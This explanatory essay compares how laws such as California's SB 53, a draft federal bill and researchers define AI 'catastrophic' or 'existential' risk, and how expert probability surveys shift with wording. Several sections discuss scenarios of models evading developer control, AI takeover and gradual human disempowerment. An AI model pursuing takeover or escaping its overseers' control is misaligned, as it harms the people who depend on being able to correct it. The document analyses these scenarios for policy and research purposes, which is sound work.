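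Cimino is right about the numbers, but the draft seems to cover fewer causes than SB 53. As Politico described the draft, the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. SB 53 also lists chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as murder, assault, extortion and theft by an unsupervised model.

The comparison with California also leaves out the threshold's purpose. In SB 53, it helps determine which risks a company must write about. If a company wrongly decides that a risk falls below the threshold, the public loses some information, whereas under AEGIS the same mistake could leave a dangerous model in use. A legislator could think 50 casualties is a sensible threshold for disclosure and still want to discuss whether it is suitable when it affects which models stay in use.

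It is harder to judge whether other powers would remain intact. Politico reported that the draft explicitly prohibits every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. Anthropic faced such a suspension in June 2026, when export controls forced it to withdraw two of its models for nearly three weeks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

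Cimino's reply is hard to accept if the prohibition applies whatever the agency's reason. But the prohibition may resemble a clause in the FRONTIER Act, which also makes one procedure the only way to stop a model and binds even the president. That clause covers only actions based, at least in substantial part, on an imminent catastrophic risk, so an agency could still restrict a model for another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign government. If the prohibition is limited in the same way, Cimino's claim would be largely correct.

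AEGIS would override state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. In September, Encode AI had signed a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that urged senators to let states go beyond federal rules. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so the disagreement is partly about whether AEGIS is strong enough to justify overriding state rules. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

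### Fifty casualties and ordinary disasters

Fairly ordinary disasters are large enough to count as catastrophes under these laws. The U.S. National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration counted 27 weather and climate disasters in 2024 that each cost the country at least $1 billion. Its totals include some losses, such as interrupted business, that SB 53 may not count, but many of these disasters would easily pass the law's damage threshold. A plane crash can pass the casualty threshold. The collision over Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people.

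Bostrom and Cirkovic considered an event with 10,000 deaths too small to be a global catastrophe, though that is about 200 times the death threshold in California's SB 53. A legislature has good reason to care about an accident that kills 60 people and can call it catastrophic, so the lower threshold doesn't make SB 53 badly designed. But a company's report of a catastrophic risk under SB 53 is not evidence that the company fears anything on the scale of a world war.

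The threshold for reporting can reasonably be low because a needless report takes up only some staff time, while a missed one may hide a fault that later causes a much larger accident. This is also a reason to collect reports of incidents in which nobody was hurt, as the FRONTIER Act would. In some cases, SB 53 requires a report after a single injury rather than 50.

Stopping a model has greater downsides. Its customers lose a service they may depend on, its developer loses revenue, and an official could abuse the power to punish a company or help its rival. Suppose a suspension costs $2 billion. If the worst plausible outcome is $1 billion of damage, the suspension isn't worth it on financial grounds even if the disaster is certain. If the model might cause $1 trillion of damage, a suspension that removed the danger would be worth its cost if the probability of that damage were at least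 0.2%. The decision depends on both the size and the probability of the damage, and a $1 billion threshold sets only a minimum size.

Regulators don't necessarily have to wait for evidence of many deaths, even when the cost of a suspension is high. In January 2024 American aviation regulators grounded 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9 aircraft after a panel blew off one in flight, although nobody had died. Inspectors could check the other planes for the same fault before they returned to service. An AI model may be harder to inspect, so it may be harder to know when to lift a suspension.

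In a law that lets officials stop AI models, the word "imminent" probably matters more than the figure of 50 casualties. The models that worry people most could plausibly harm far more than 50 people, so the casualty requirement would seldom prevent officials from stopping them, but the imminence requirement could. OpenAI's tests showed that GPT-6 Astra could break into well-defended computers, but they didn't show that anyone was about to use it to cause a disaster. If officials must identify an attack that is about to happen, they may have to wait until it is too late to stop it.

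The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". This may be less strict than it sounds, because the risk must be present or impending but the disaster itself may not have to be. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might pose a present risk even if the attack were years away. A court might not accept that reading, since the word "imminent" would then add little meaning.

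Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their proposal covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials enforcing the ban would have to decide when a system had reached human level, but they would not have to predict a number of deaths or show that any were imminent.

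Others want to give the government a power stronger than collecting reports but weaker than stopping a model. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the FRONTIER Act, asked the Act's sponsors to let the government make companies fix weak safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Trahan's November revisions would let federal officials order such corrections. Such an order would usually cost a company less than a suspension, so officials could reasonably issue one on weaker evidence.

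## Which outcomes count under which definition?

A disaster can be catastrophic under California's SB 53 but far too small to meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. It can also meet Bostrom's definition but not SB 53's. The table below applies these two definitions and four others to eight hypothetical outcomes. The severe-harm column uses OpenAI's 2025 definition. The global-catastrophe column uses Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 figures, under which 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage would clearly count. Some forecasting studies instead set the threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people.

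The table assumes that a frontier model contributed materially to every outcome. "Depends" means that the description leaves out something the definition requires.

| Outcome | SB 53 | OpenAI's severe harm | Global catastrophe (2008 figures) | Death of 10% of humanity | Literal extinction | Existential catastrophe (Bostrom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack destroys $2 billion of property and kills nobody | Depends | No | No | No | No | No |
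| An AI-assisted pathogen kills 5,000 people | Depends | Yes | Probably not | No | No | No |
| A pandemic kills a billion people, and humanity recovers | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A collapse kills 90% of people, and humanity never recovers | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A permanent world dictatorship takes power with few deaths | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | No | No | Probably |
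| Humans slowly lose control, with no single incident | No | Depends | Depends | Depends | No | Depends |
| AI kills everyone, and its successors flourish | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| AI kills everyone, and nothing of value follows | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The doubtful cells

SB 53 is hard to apply because it covers harm only if a model caused it in one of three listed ways. The damage from the $2 billion cyberattack is twice the law's threshold, but the attack might not count if a criminal closely directed the model. The two disease outcomes count if the model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon. But even an outbreak that killed a billion people might not count if a scientist used a model to study a virus while developing a vaccine and the virus escaped by accident, because there would arguably be no weapon.

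The collapse counts under SB 53 if a single incident, such as an unsupervised model's attack on a power grid, caused enough of the harm. Years of famine afterwards might not count as part of that incident. The last two outcomes are easier to classify, because the killing of eight billion people by an AI would almost certainly include at least one incident with more than 50 deaths.

The pathogen that kills 5,000 people causes too few deaths to count as a global catastrophe on that basis alone. If it also disrupted enough trade to cost more than $10 billion, it would fall between Bostrom and Cirkovic's two examples, which leave open whether it counts.

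The dictatorship probably meets none of the thresholds for deaths or damage. Someone could argue that it kills people indirectly, for instance by blocking medical research that would have saved millions. MichaelA would not call a similar case a global catastrophe for that reason alone, but accepts that the point is debatable. The 2008 definition covers worldwide tyranny in its wording, though probably not in its figures. SB 53 probably doesn't cover it, because a dictator giving orders to an obedient AI would be supervising it. The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which could be a large exception if the regime began in Washington and wrote its own laws. The dictatorship is only "probably" an existential catastrophe because a permanent ruler might still let humanity achieve much of its potential.

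Whether the slow loss of control meets a casualty threshold depends on what happens to people once they have no influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version in which AI takes over paid work until people can't afford what they need to survive. That could easily kill thousands, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't require the deaths to come from one incident. If the AI systems instead kept everyone comfortable, there might be no extra deaths. Under Bostrom's definition, the answer depends instead on whether the future those systems create is worth having.

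If AI systems killed humanity and then flourished, this would probably not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, which concerns Earth-originating intelligent life and so includes the AI systems. MichaelA's test instead excludes replacement by a descendant "which we'd be happy to be replaced by". People would presumably not be happy to be replaced by something that killed them, so the exclusion would not apply, even if the AI systems flourished.

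### Definitions that are not nested

Only four of the six definitions fit inside one another, and only if extinction comes about by killing. An event that kills everyone also kills a tenth of humanity, which is more than the 10 million deaths of a global catastrophe and the thousands that OpenAI requires. But if people stopped having children and the last generation died of old age, humanity would go extinct without anyone dying early.

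Bostrom's definition doesn't fit into this sequence. A permanent dictatorship can be an existential catastrophe without meeting any casualty threshold. A pandemic that kills a billion people meets three of the thresholds but is not an existential catastrophe if humanity recovers. Even extinction is not always an existential catastrophe, as the case of the flourishing successors shows. SB 53 doesn't fit either, although its figures are the lowest in the table. A $300 billion cyberattack by criminals who kept close control of their model would be a severe harm under OpenAI's definition but might not count under SB 53.

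If a definition of existential catastrophe includes outcomes with few deaths, a forecaster can consistently think an existential catastrophe is more likely than an event that kills a tenth of humanity. Suppose a forecaster sees a 3% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, and expects a third of those disasters to be permanent. The forecaster also sees a separate 4% chance of a permanent dictatorship with few deaths. Their probability of existential catastrophe is then 1% + 4%, or 5%, which is higher than their 3% probability of mass death.

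The choice of definition affects what a safety test can establish. A company might show that its model could not help anyone kill thousands of people, but the same model could still help make a dictatorship permanent.

MichaelA adds an overlapping category, the suffering catastrophe, meaning suffering on an astronomical scale. Many permanent dystopias would qualify. But if a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and the rest full of happiness, some people would say that humanity had achieved its potential despite a suffering catastrophe. The victims might also be animals or digital minds, which a count of human deaths would miss.

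### Kasirzadeh's decisive and accumulative risks

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). On the decisive route, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her main example is Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that kills everyone because someone told it to make as many paper clips as possible.

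On the accumulative route, many smaller harms weaken society over a long period, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. This doesn't require superintelligence. Separate AI systems in finance, the media and security each cause limited damage, but a failure in one area makes the others more fragile.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a 2035 scenario called the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilization and rights infringement. Fake videos have become almost impossible to detect, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automated trading has made markets unstable. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash and riots begin. People no longer trust their governments or the news, which makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

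Kasirzadeh presents the decisive view as the conventional one and quotes Ord, who calls an existential catastrophe a "single decisive event". But a decisive event need not be abrupt, and Ord accepts that the process leading to it can be slow. Kasirzadeh's two types are therefore better understood as different causes of an existential catastrophe than as different outcomes. If the collapse in the MISTER scenario is permanent, it belongs in the same row of the table as any other collapse without recovery.

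The main objection, which Kasirzadeh raises herself, is that past civilisations have collapsed without causing human extinction or a permanent worldwide collapse. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and notes that COVID-19 quickly grew from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent. Economies and supply chains recovered, which if anything supports the objection. She explains in detail how society might collapse, but says much less about why survivors could not rebuild over the following centuries.

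She also responds to the objection that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms, arguing that a complicated model is more realistic than a simple story about paper clips. The model may be more realistic, but that doesn't make it better at prediction. She acknowledges that researchers still need to test the idea with simulations and find warning signs that society is close to a critical threshold. There is little evidence yet for her claim that the accumulative route is no less likely than the decisive one, although the same is true of most probability estimates in this field.

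### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", a slow route to disaster that does not require a collapse. The economy might keep growing and governments might keep working, but no longer for the benefit of people.

*Position*, a version of their argument for a machine-learning conference, starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI can do the work better, that reason disappears. Companies and officials then face pressure to remove people from decisions, and competitors displace those who refuse. Changes in one area also weaken resistance in the others. For example, people who have lost their economic importance may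 find it harder to make the state protect them.

Even if no AI seizes power, people might permanently lose the ability to change course, and that could be an existential catastrophe.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, makes the strongest criticism. It argues that the convincing versions of the scenario depend either on misaligned AI or on power passing to a small group of humans. People who lose their wages can still own shares and land, and an honest AI could invest for them. Governments could tax any income that went to AI systems. AI might produce most films and articles, but humans with money would still choose which ones to pay for.

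The leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies seem especially unlikely to lose control if their AI systems are aligned. They could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen to them, and there are few enough of them that they might agree to stop it. The notes estimate that total human disempowerment with aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. They also question whether handing over decisions is bad, since aligned AI might govern better than people do.

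Competition is the best reason to doubt this reassurance. If one company lets AI make every decision in seconds while a rival waits for its managers to approve each one, and speed decides which company survives, the survivor will be the one whose managers gave up control. Its shareholders would still own it, however, and could vote to change how it was run. Much therefore depends on how many rivals there are and how much of a disadvantage caution is. According to the notes, the argument is more plausible in a world with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and AI systems that don't seek power but represent people's interests slightly badly.

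Even if this criticism is right, the outcome may just belong in a different row of the table. If most people lose their influence and a few hundred owners and officials keep theirs, the outcome resembles the permanent dictatorship more than the slow loss of human control. It could still be an existential catastrophe with few deaths.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for leaving out resistance. He argues that they describe only feedback loops that increase the danger, whereas people who feel threatened by a technology tend to organise against it. He cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who recently campaigned for rules on AI. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control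 less likely.

His history shows that people are likely to resist, but not that they would succeed. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to keep any revolution in check. Resistance could also push a process that had been almost bloodless past OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, if soldiers or police killed thousands of protesters.

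### Why "single incident" leaves out slow disasters

An earlier draft of SB 53 covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Its casualty threshold was more than 100 people. By the time a committee of the California State Assembly analysed an amended version, legislators had widened the definition by lowering the threshold to 50 and narrowed it by keeping only "single incident".

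The older wording might have covered thousands of small thefts by copies of one AI agent. It would probably not have covered gradual disempowerment, because someone normally plans a scheme. In Kulveit's account, the outcome results from millions of separate decisions, many of which look sensible to the people who make them. The draft also required casualties or $1 billion of damage.

The final law would cover part of Kasirzadeh's scenario. If an unsupervised frontier model carried out the attack on the power grids, the blackout would probably count as a single incident, but the years of manipulation and lost trust would not, even though they are why society can't recover. A company that assessed only the attack might reasonably expect engineers to restore power within days. Each developer's contribution to the earlier damage might also be too small to be material.

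The narrow wording makes practical sense because a developer can test whether its model is able to attack a power grid, but not whether society will come to rely on AI too much. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* therefore places much of the work of managing gradual loss of control outside the AI companies, in decisions about how society adopts AI and whether people's basic needs are met. Kasirzadeh suggests a network of local and regional bodies that would monitor the effects of AI, much as environmental agencies monitor pollution. These bodies could act before anyone died, but they would first have to distinguish dangerous changes from ordinary social change.

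## How much do expert probabilities change with the definition?

When the same people estimate the chance of more than one kind of AI disaster, their answers usually differ by a factor of two to six. In one study, a group of sceptics gave estimates for different outcomes that differed by a factor of 250. But few studies have asked the same people about several outcomes. Comparing figures from different studies is risky because the wording, the respondents and the date usually change along with the definition.

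### A tenth of humanity, or nearly everyone

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in four stages from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, there were 169 participants. They included 89 experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. FRI rewarded participants for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

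FRI published the results of its tournament in 2023. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes together, and the table below shows them with the tournament's medians for AI alone. In the AI rows, "experts" means the specialists in AI.

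| Outcome by 2100 (forecasts from 2022) | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% | 0.38% |
| *AI: catastrophe ÷ extinction* | *4* | *5.6* |
| Any cause kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Any cause leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 6% | 1% |
| *Any cause: catastrophe ÷ extinction* | *3.3* | *9* |

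A disaster that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive will almost always have killed a tenth of humanity within some five-year period, unless the population declines very slowly. Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe therefore gives roughly the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction. For AI, the specialists' figures give 25% and the superforecasters' give 18%. The two groups disagreed much more about the probability of an AI catastrophe, which the specialists put 5.6 times as high as the superforecasters did.

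These ratios are only rough, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. Suppose three people give catastrophe probabilities of 1%, 10% and 20%, and extinction probabilities of 0.9%, 0.1% and 5%, respectively. The medians are 10% and 0.9%, a ratio of about 11. But the individual ratios are 1.1, 100 and 4, and their median is 4.

For AI, the forecasts depended slightly more on who was forecasting than on which outcome they forecast. The specialists gave a 3% chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, which is higher than the 2.13% chance the superforecasters gave that it would kill at least a tenth of humanity. Someone comparing only those two numbers might think the groups roughly agreed.

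The forecasts are also old. Participants last updated them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given a 21.4% chance to the result language models later achieved on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and the superforecasters had given it 9.3%. For MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the figures were 25% and 7.2%. Both groups may therefore have underestimated AI's dangers too. It is less clear that the ratios would change, since faster progress could raise the chances of both catastrophe and extinction.

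Other writers use the 10% cut-off differently. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it *affects* about 10% of the world's population but humanity can eventually recover. One of their historical examples is the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people. That was roughly 3% to 6% of the people then alive, so it would not have been a catastrophe by FRI's definition. Another example is mass unemployment severe enough to destabilise whole economies, which could affect a tenth of humanity while killing far fewer.

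### Christiano's three probabilities

In April 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *My views on “doom”*, which gives separate probabilities for an AI takeover, for mass death and for humanity irreversibly damaging its future. He uses “powerful AI” to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome (Christiano, April 2023) | Probability | How it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| Humans build AI systems that take over | 22% | |
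| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without a takeover, 15% other routes, such as a permanent dystopia |

Christiano could therefore have given his p(doom) as 20%, 22% or 46% without changing his mind. His probabilities for AI takeover (22%) and mass death (20%) are almost equal, but he gives only an 11% chance that both happen. He gives another 11% chance that AI takes over and most people survive, and a 9% chance that most people die without an AI takeover.

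None of the three figures is a probability of literal extinction, since "most humans" could mean 51% of them. The 46% is the closest to existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, but it includes all of the 9% for mass death without a takeover. Some of those outcomes might not qualify, because the survivors of a war that killed most people might rebuild.

Christiano warned readers not to take the numbers too precisely, writing that he might say 33% one day, 50% the next and 66% the day after, with no new evidence. The difference between his 20% and 22% therefore means very little. The 46% is more clearly distinct because it includes the 22%, so it must be larger however rough the two estimates are.

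More recently, Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Christiano has warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline refers to extinction, but a warning about loss of control does not necessarily mean that everyone will die. In 2023, Christiano's estimates gave an AI takeover only about an even chance of killing most people.

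### Sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to find out why they disagreed about AI risk. Everyone in the "concerned" group was an expert in a relevant field, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. In the results, published in March 2024, the median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

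FRI's definition of existential catastrophe in this study was much narrower than Bostrom's. Apart from extinction, it covered only a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent dictatorship with a working economy would not count.

FRI also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, major declines in population and very low self-reported well-being. The concerned group's median was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%.

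| Median forecast (2023) | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio between groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | About 20 points |
| Severe negative effects within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 points |

The disagreement almost disappears when measured as the ratio of the two groups' medians, but only halves when measured as the difference between them. The ratio is a better guide to how much the groups' views differ, since 0.12% is about one chance in 800 and 20% is one in five. For someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, the difference in percentage points may be more useful, because the expected loss depends on it.

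The broader question changed both the outcomes and the deadline, so we can't tell how much of the sceptics' 250-fold increase was due to the definition. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 would rise to only about 1.5% over a thousand years. The sceptics must therefore have thought that the danger would grow later, or that the milder outcomes were far more likely than existential catastrophe, or both.

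The same calculation gives about 94% for the concerned group, but they answered 40%, even with the milder outcomes included. They evidently expected much of the danger to come this century, perhaps because they thought humanity would be fairly safe if it got through the arrival of powerful AI. Existential catastrophes by 2100 could make up half of their 40%, but no more than about 0.4% of the sceptics' 30%.

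FRI chose only 22 people, and chose them because they disagreed, so neither median represents experts in general. Discussion did little to narrow the disagreement between the two groups. They looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that might change their minds, but FRI expected one of the best of these to narrow the 20-point gap on existential catastrophe by only about one percentage point.

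### How AI Impacts asks researchers about extinction

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Most newspaper figures for what "AI researchers" think about extinction come from these surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the 2024 survey. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the researchers answered the 2024 survey in December of that year and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026.

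The central question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents see a version with a time limit, and others see one where the cause is loss of control.

| Version | Answers from | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
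| The same, within the next 100 years | 2023 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 2023 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |

None of these versions is about extinction alone, so it is wrong to report that AI researchers see a 10% chance of human extinction, as Portfolio also points out. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of permanently taking control but will never kill everyone should answer 10%. So should one who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and will not take control without killing everyone.

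We can learn little from the surveys about how much the definition of the outcome matters, because it is the same in every row. Only the cause and the deadline vary. In 2023, a 100-year deadline made little difference. The mean was slightly lower with it, and the median was the same. Either researchers thought most of the danger would come within a century, or they already had roughly a century in mind when the question gave no deadline.

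AI Impacts also asks about the long-term effects of high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divide 100% among outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example of the worst. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. For the versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment, between 41.2% and 51.4% gave at least 10%, according to the passage of the study that IFLScience quoted. "Extremely bad" is arguably the broader category, so on the definition alone its probability should have been at least as high. But respondents also had to divide their probability among good and neutral outcomes, which may have reminded them of other ways things could go.

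IFLScience gives 5% as the researchers' "mean" prediction, but 5% was the median. The mean was 16%, because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. Both figures came from the same answers, but a reader who saw them in separate articles might think that researchers had changed their minds or that the articles covered different disasters.

### Wording and round numbers

The version of the question that names loss of control has a narrower cause than the general one. Any extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is also caused by advances in AI, so the general version can't be less likely. Yet in 2023 the median answer was 5% for the general version and 10% for the narrower one. AI Impacts randomly assigned the versions to different people, so the respondents weren't contradicting themselves. But random groups of several hundred researchers should hold similar views,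 so the difference is most likely due to the wording.

Psychologists have found the same effect with more familiar disasters. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people gave a higher probability to a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America from any cause. A named cause makes the disaster easier to imagine. The question about loss of control may work the same way by giving researchers a particular story to think about.

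The effect is also smaller than the medians suggest. The mean for the loss-of-control version was only a fifth higher, at 19.4% compared with 16.2%. People asked for a probability like this tend to pick round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when about one respondent in ten changes their answer. The share who gave at least 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% across the versions. The 51.4% must be from the loss-of-control version, because it was the only one with a median as high as 10%.

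The apparent doubling between 2023 and 2024 has a similar explanation. The general question kept the same wording. Its median answer rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined the three versions from 2024, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If two in every hundred had said 5% instead, the combined median would have been below 10%. Researchers probably became somewhat more worried, but the means are better evidence of how much.

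Small changes in wording can have much larger effects on other questions. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to automate every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the dates are 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also found that different framings of such questions produced substantially different results. Wording could therefore explain some or all of a gap between the answers to two questions about AI disaster, even if the two definitions differ in meaning.

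Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, one objection was that some questions tell respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence exists. This objection is reasonable when people quote the resulting probability without the assumption. However, the three versions about extinction or disempowerment don't make that assumption, and the question that does drew fewer answers of 10% or more. His general objection to the survey's perspective is harder to test because every version mentions extinction, and a survey that never mentioned it might get lower figures.

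Answers also depend on whether people are estimating a probability or choosing a priority. Portfolio describes another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is compatible with a median probability of 10%, because someone can think there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster in the distant future and still worry more about false information this year.

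### Who answers the question

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard University gave a mean probability of 50.5% on a question adapted from AI Impacts' general version. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. The paper suggests several reasons for the difference. People who attend an event about existential risk are likely to be unusually worried about it. The question added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", and the audience chose from bands instead of writing down a number. More than two years had also passed between the surveys, and AI had become much more capable.

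The Harvard comparison can't separate these influences, but people were estimating nearly the same outcome, so the definition explains little of the gap. A tenfold difference is larger than the difference between the probabilities that either group in FRI's tournament gave for catastrophe and extinction.

Surveys of professionals have selection problems too. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at the venues it used to find people. Those researchers may know more about the newest models, but they have a financial interest in the industry, and it isn't obvious whether adding them would raise or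 lower the figures.

There is no good way to decide which group is right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, which makes it hard to know how far to trust their probabilities. Answers to the same question can also vary widely within one group. Individual AI researchers' answers to the 2023 question ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put the same question to 241 AI models.

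### Four versions of 10%

In 2026 several groups and individuals put the probability of AI disaster at about 10%, but they meant different outcomes, and most used different deadlines.

| Who | Outcome | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|
| International experts surveyed for the MIT AI Risk Initiative | More than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses | Five years, without further safeguards |
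| Researchers in AI Impacts' survey (answers from December 2024) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Death of all humans | Potentially within a decade |
| Evan Hubinger (September 2026) | Human extinction, at *over* 10% | The next decade |

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports both the Hinton and MIT figures, and introduces the MIT estimate with the remark that "Not all estimates are that alarming". The remark is fair because the death of everyone would mean about 8,000 times as many deaths as the million in the MIT estimate, but both figures give the same 10% probability.

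The MIT figure comes from a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others'. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 272 participants, of whom 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Only nine listed a frontier AI company as their employer. A group that works on AI risk may be more worried than AI researchers in general, so its 10% estimate for a much smaller disaster looks fairly moderate.

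If the MIT experts' yearly probability stayed the same for another five years, their chance of a disaster over the decade would be 1 − 0.9², or 19%. To share Hubinger's view that extinction is more than 10% likely in that time, they would have to think that more than half of AI disasters above the MIT threshold would kill everyone. The AI specialists in FRI's tournament thought that only about a quarter of much larger disasters would end in extinction. Most of the MIT experts are therefore probably much less worried about extinction than Hubinger is.

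News reports sometimes change the endpoint by accident. Hubinger gave his estimate for "within the next decade", which runs until 2036. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly, but the summary above it uses "this decade", which ends in about four years. If the risk Hubinger estimated were exactly 10% and spread evenly over the ten years, the chance of extinction before the end of 2030 would be only about 4%.

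A Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek in September 2026 also changes the definition. The article is about whether AI is going to kill us all, and it recommends FRI's surveys of experts and forecasters as the best available attempt at an answer. But the question it describes, which FRI asked them in late spring 2026, was about an AI disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

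## How can experts agree on "catastrophic risk" and mean different outcomes?

Two people who both say that AI poses a 10% catastrophic risk may agree about the future, or they may be using the same word for different outcomes. Philosophers have a test for whether people who seem to disagree are only using a word differently. With a small change, the test also works on apparent agreement.

### Chalmers's test for verbal disputes

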